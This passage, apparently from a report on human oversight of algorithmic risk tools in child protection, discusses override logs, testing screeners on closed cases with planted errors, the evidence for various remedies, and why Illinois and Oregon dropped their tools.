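Staff also can't object to an alert they never see. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults often last a long time and that alerts which fail to appear are particularly hard to detect. The equivalent in child protection is a score that is wrongly low. Allegheny's original rule required a written reason only when a supervisor screened out a flagged report, so the reasons could reveal scores that were too high but hardly any that were too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)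 recommends asking staff for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the output, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Auditing the sample without asking for reasons would take less of the staff's time.

Compulsory explanations can also produce a lot of worthless text. In two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7 per cent of the medication alerts they overrode, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For another 43 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't show what was wrong with the alert. They typed an explanation for fewer than 1 in 200, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Allegheny's supervisors doubted that anyone used what they wrote, and some staff stopped sending feedback. An agency that wants useful reasons has to reply to them, preferably by reporting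 what it changed. It also has to keep the log out of staff appraisals, or staff will write whatever they think will protect them.

### What blanket disuse takes away

All of this depends on staff looking at the output. A screener who never reads the score can't report that it is wrong. She may protect the families in her own cases from a faulty tool, but colleagues who use the score will keep getting the same errors without a warning from her.

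If a screener records her judgement and the software stores the score, an analyst can later see that the two differ. Researchers used stored records to trace the effects of the fault in Allegheny's system, but only after the event, and they could not always tell whether a screener had caught an error or ignored the score. The records lacked notes such as "four earlier reports, none on the screen", which would have led an analyst straight to the faulty database query.

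Staff who look at the score but override it out of general distrust cause a different problem, because their overrides hide the useful ones. Suppose a tool is wrong for 30 per cent of families whose household recently changed and for 5 per cent of other families. Staff who catch 60 per cent of wrong scores and override 5 per cent of correct ones will override about 22 per cent of scores for the changed households and 8 per cent for the others. An analyst would probably notice that difference. If half of the staff instead override 40 per cent of all scores, right or wrong, the rates become 31 and 24 per cent. The gap is then half as large and overrides are much more common overall, so chance could more easily explain the difference.

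Written reasons would help separate the two kinds of override, but only if sceptical staff give specific ones. A reason such as "An algorithm can't understand a family" applies to every case, so it doesn't help anyone find a fault.

### Testing overseers on closed cases

A log contains only the errors that staff noticed. To learn what share they miss, an agency has to know which outputs are wrong. It can do this by inserting errors into copies of closed cases.

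*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind for checking AI judgement in science. Testers establish the right answer independently, keep a verified version, and introduce one known error. They then compare the AI's responses to neutral instructions with its responses to an explicit request for an audit. An agency could adapt these steps to test people. A test for a child protection hotline might run as follows.

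To test whether workers catch wrong scores, a senior reviewer first confirms that the records and score in a closed case were correct. An analyst then deletes three earlier reports from a copy of the tool's input data and recalculates the score, which falls from 17 to 9. Workers who have never handled the family decide the case in the usual time, with their usual access to the full records. They also decide other cases with unaltered scores that experienced reviewers agree with. Testers use the altered scores to measure the workers' catch rate and the unaltered ones to measure their false override rate. They should also ask workers what was wrong with each score they reject, because someone who ignored every score would otherwise appear to have caught some of the errors.

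Varying the instructions helps show why workers miss errors. If they find 80 per cent of the errors when told to look for them but only 30 per cent when deciding as usual, they have the skill but aren't using it. More time per case might then help more than a training course.

Small tests give very imprecise results. For an observed catch rate h in n altered cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about:

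1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n)

A catch rate of 60 per cent measured on 25 cases has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 79 per cent. Halving the margin to about 10 points takes four times as many cases, or 100. Testing workers on 25 cases each could not reliably distinguish one who catches 60 per cent of errors from one who catches 80 per cent.

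Estimating the false override rate also takes a large sample. Suppose a worker catches 60 of 100 altered scores and wrongly rejects 5 of 100 unaltered ones. The ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate is 12, above the 9 needed to improve on a tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. But the true false override rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, and at 11 per cent the ratio is only 5.5. At Douglas County's pace of 12 minutes a report, reviewing those 200 cases would take 40 hours, and it would still be unclear whether the worker's overrides help.

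Agencies will therefore learn more about teams than about individuals. If ten workers each judge 25 different altered cases, the margin of error for their average catch rate is about 6 percentage points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport baggage screening, likewise recommends aggregating results and using a large, representative library of test images. In child protection, the library should include missing reports, records attached to the wrong person and invented sentences in case notes, because workers who catch one kind of error may miss another.

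The proportion of altered cases also affects the results. Baggage screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare, and hotline staff may likewise miss more wrong scores when those are rare. A test in which half of the scores are wrong will probably make staff look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. A realistic share of errors avoids this but requires far more cases. If 10 per cent of scores were wrong, staff would have to judge 1,000 cases to see 100 wrong scores, which would take about 200 hours.

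Airport screening software projects fake images of prohibited items onto 1 to 4 per cent of bags during live work. Screeners learn whether an item was fake as soon as they respond, so the test does little harm because they can then inspect the real bag. A false score in a live child protection case could lead a team to close a report about a child in danger, or send an investigator to a family that never agreed to take part in a test. Correcting the score right after the decision would not fully undo the harm, since the false score could already have influenced the team's discussion and notes. Agencies can run the same test on closed cases without exposing any family to the error, so there is no good reason to accept the risk.

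### Which remedies improve judgement

An agency that measures both rates can tell whether a remedy makes staff better at identifying wrong outputs or only changes how readily they object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the main remedies as already known, including having staff make their own judgement before they see the output and showing them ranges instead of single figures, but the evidence that these remedies work is limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that empirical research on oversight relies mainly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Most of the results below come from such studies.

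| Remedy | Measured effect | Better discrimination or changed readiness? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Douglas County's teams changed two decisions after seeing scores | Unknown, as neither Colorado trial varied the order |
| Prompts to verify | No fewer errors in Skitka's flight simulator | Neither |
| Evidence without a recommendation (2026) | Same threshold as with no AI, and no significant gain in sensitivity | Prevents a shift in readiness |
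| Explanations of the answer (2025) | More reliance on right and wrong answers alike | Readiness |
| Sources, or visible contradictions (2025) | Less reliance on wrong answers | Probably discrimination |
| Training on kinds of error | Commission errors down from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, omission errors unchanged | Unclear without the false override rate |
| Explanations with feedback on right answers (2025) | Combined performance of g = 0.30, against −0.31 with explanations alone | Possibly discrimination, but not a randomised comparison |
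| Adjustable outputs | Share choosing the model up from 47 to 71 per cent | Readiness to use the model |
| Review by a second person | Pairs no better than individuals in the simulator | Neither, when both see the same information |

Unlike a general instruction to be careful, the most promising remedies give people evidence about the particular case. People can use a source to see that a sentence in a draft is false, and workers can learn from feedback which kinds of case the tool handles badly.

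Adjustable outputs may reduce disuse, but an agency shouldn't count them as a safeguard against the tool's errors.

Asking social workers for their judgement before showing them the score is worth doing for the record it creates, even if it doesn't improve decisions. An agency could test whether this improves decisions by showing the score before the judgement in half of its replayed cases and after it in the other half.

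Showing staff how uncertain a tool is has had mixed results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits of both confidence scores and training for overseers as inconsistent. In Douglas County, the screen showed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams never discussed it. On some tasks, people have been more accurate when software offered a set of plausible answers and they had to choose one. That design would not suit hotline screening, which has only two options. The set would contain either one answer, which leaves staff no choice, or both, which shows only that the tool is unsure.

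A screening team might do better than Skitka's pairs if one member checked the family's records without seeing the score while another read it.

### Why Illinois and Oregon withdrew their tools

If social workers' aversion to algorithms protects the public at system level, the history of tools that agencies have dropped should show signs of it. Illinois is the more favourable example, because the alerts from Rapid Safety Feedback alarmed and overwhelmed its caseworkers. The Chronicle of Social Change lists this as one of three apparent factors in the state's 2017 decision to drop the tool. The others were the deaths of several children whom the tool had not rated as high risk, and the agency's award of the contract without competitive bidding.

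A new director, Beverly Walker, decided not to continue the contract because, she said, the software had failed to predict the bad cases. Capitol Fax, citing the *Chicago Tribune*'s reporting, noted that one child who died at 17 months had no high-risk score despite at least ten abuse investigations. Caseworkers, by contrast, had reportedly complained that the software produced too many alerts. The *Tribune* had also investigated the department's no-bid contracts earlier that year, and an official inquiry found that the department had wrongly processed this one as a grant.

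Outsiders know little about what the caseworkers did with their objections. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues asked four people for interviews about the Illinois programme. Two declined and two didn't reply, so their account rests on documents and press reports. Staff alarm probably contributed to the withdrawal, but the published evidence points more strongly to the deaths, the contract and a change of director.

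A log of specific errors could also have helped in Illinois. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the *Tribune* had found many data entry errors in two of the deaths, and that the system did not link investigations of one child to those of siblings or other adults in the home. State rules had also forced the agency to erase unfounded allegations, according to Route Fifty. Eckerd Connects said accurate data would have produced different results. Caseworkers who knew the families could have noticed a missing sibling. If they had reported such gaps and someone had collected the reports, the agency could have tested Eckerd's claim. Redden and colleagues could find no impact assessment or user testing of the tool.

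Oregon shows even less sign of staff influence. On 19 May 2022, the state's Department of Human Services told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using its Safety at Screening Tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the email cited "extensive analysis" and the aim of reducing disparities in who gets investigated. A few weeks earlier, the Associated Press had publicised research on racial gaps in Allegheny's scores, and Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon, had then questioned the department about bias.

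The department denied that the coverage had caused its decision. A spokesman said in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022) that the department had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process, and that the score could not be combined with the new process, the Structured Decision Making checklist. If that date is right, the change began before the news stories. But the spokesman also told Ho and Burke that the decision to replace the algorithm completely was recent, and he would not give further details. The coverage may have sped up a change that managers were already making.

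Outside research could have had only an indirect effect, since it concerned Allegheny's tool. Oregon's version used only child welfare data and included a correction intended to reduce racial bias. Neither news report mentions objections from hotline workers. Workers may have complained in private, but there is no published evidence that their aversion caused the withdrawal.

These two cases give little support to the idea that staff aversion protects the public from a bad tool, and the wider record is similar. Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, five of them in child protection. The reasons overlapped, with agencies' own doubts about effectiveness contributing in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. The list has no category for staff objections. Some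 of the doubts about effectiveness may have started with frontline complaints, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published categories. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which analyses 40 abandoned systems, finds that campaigns against them begin when people discover and diagnose a harm. Frontline staff are well placed to do both if they look at the outputs and have somewhere to report what they find.

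Some staff have objected more visibly. According to the headline of a 2018 Swedish news story cited by Redden and colleagues, 12 of 16 people were resigning in protest at their municipality's "benefits robot". Resignations are hard for managers to overlook, but they also remove people who could have checked the robot's decisions.
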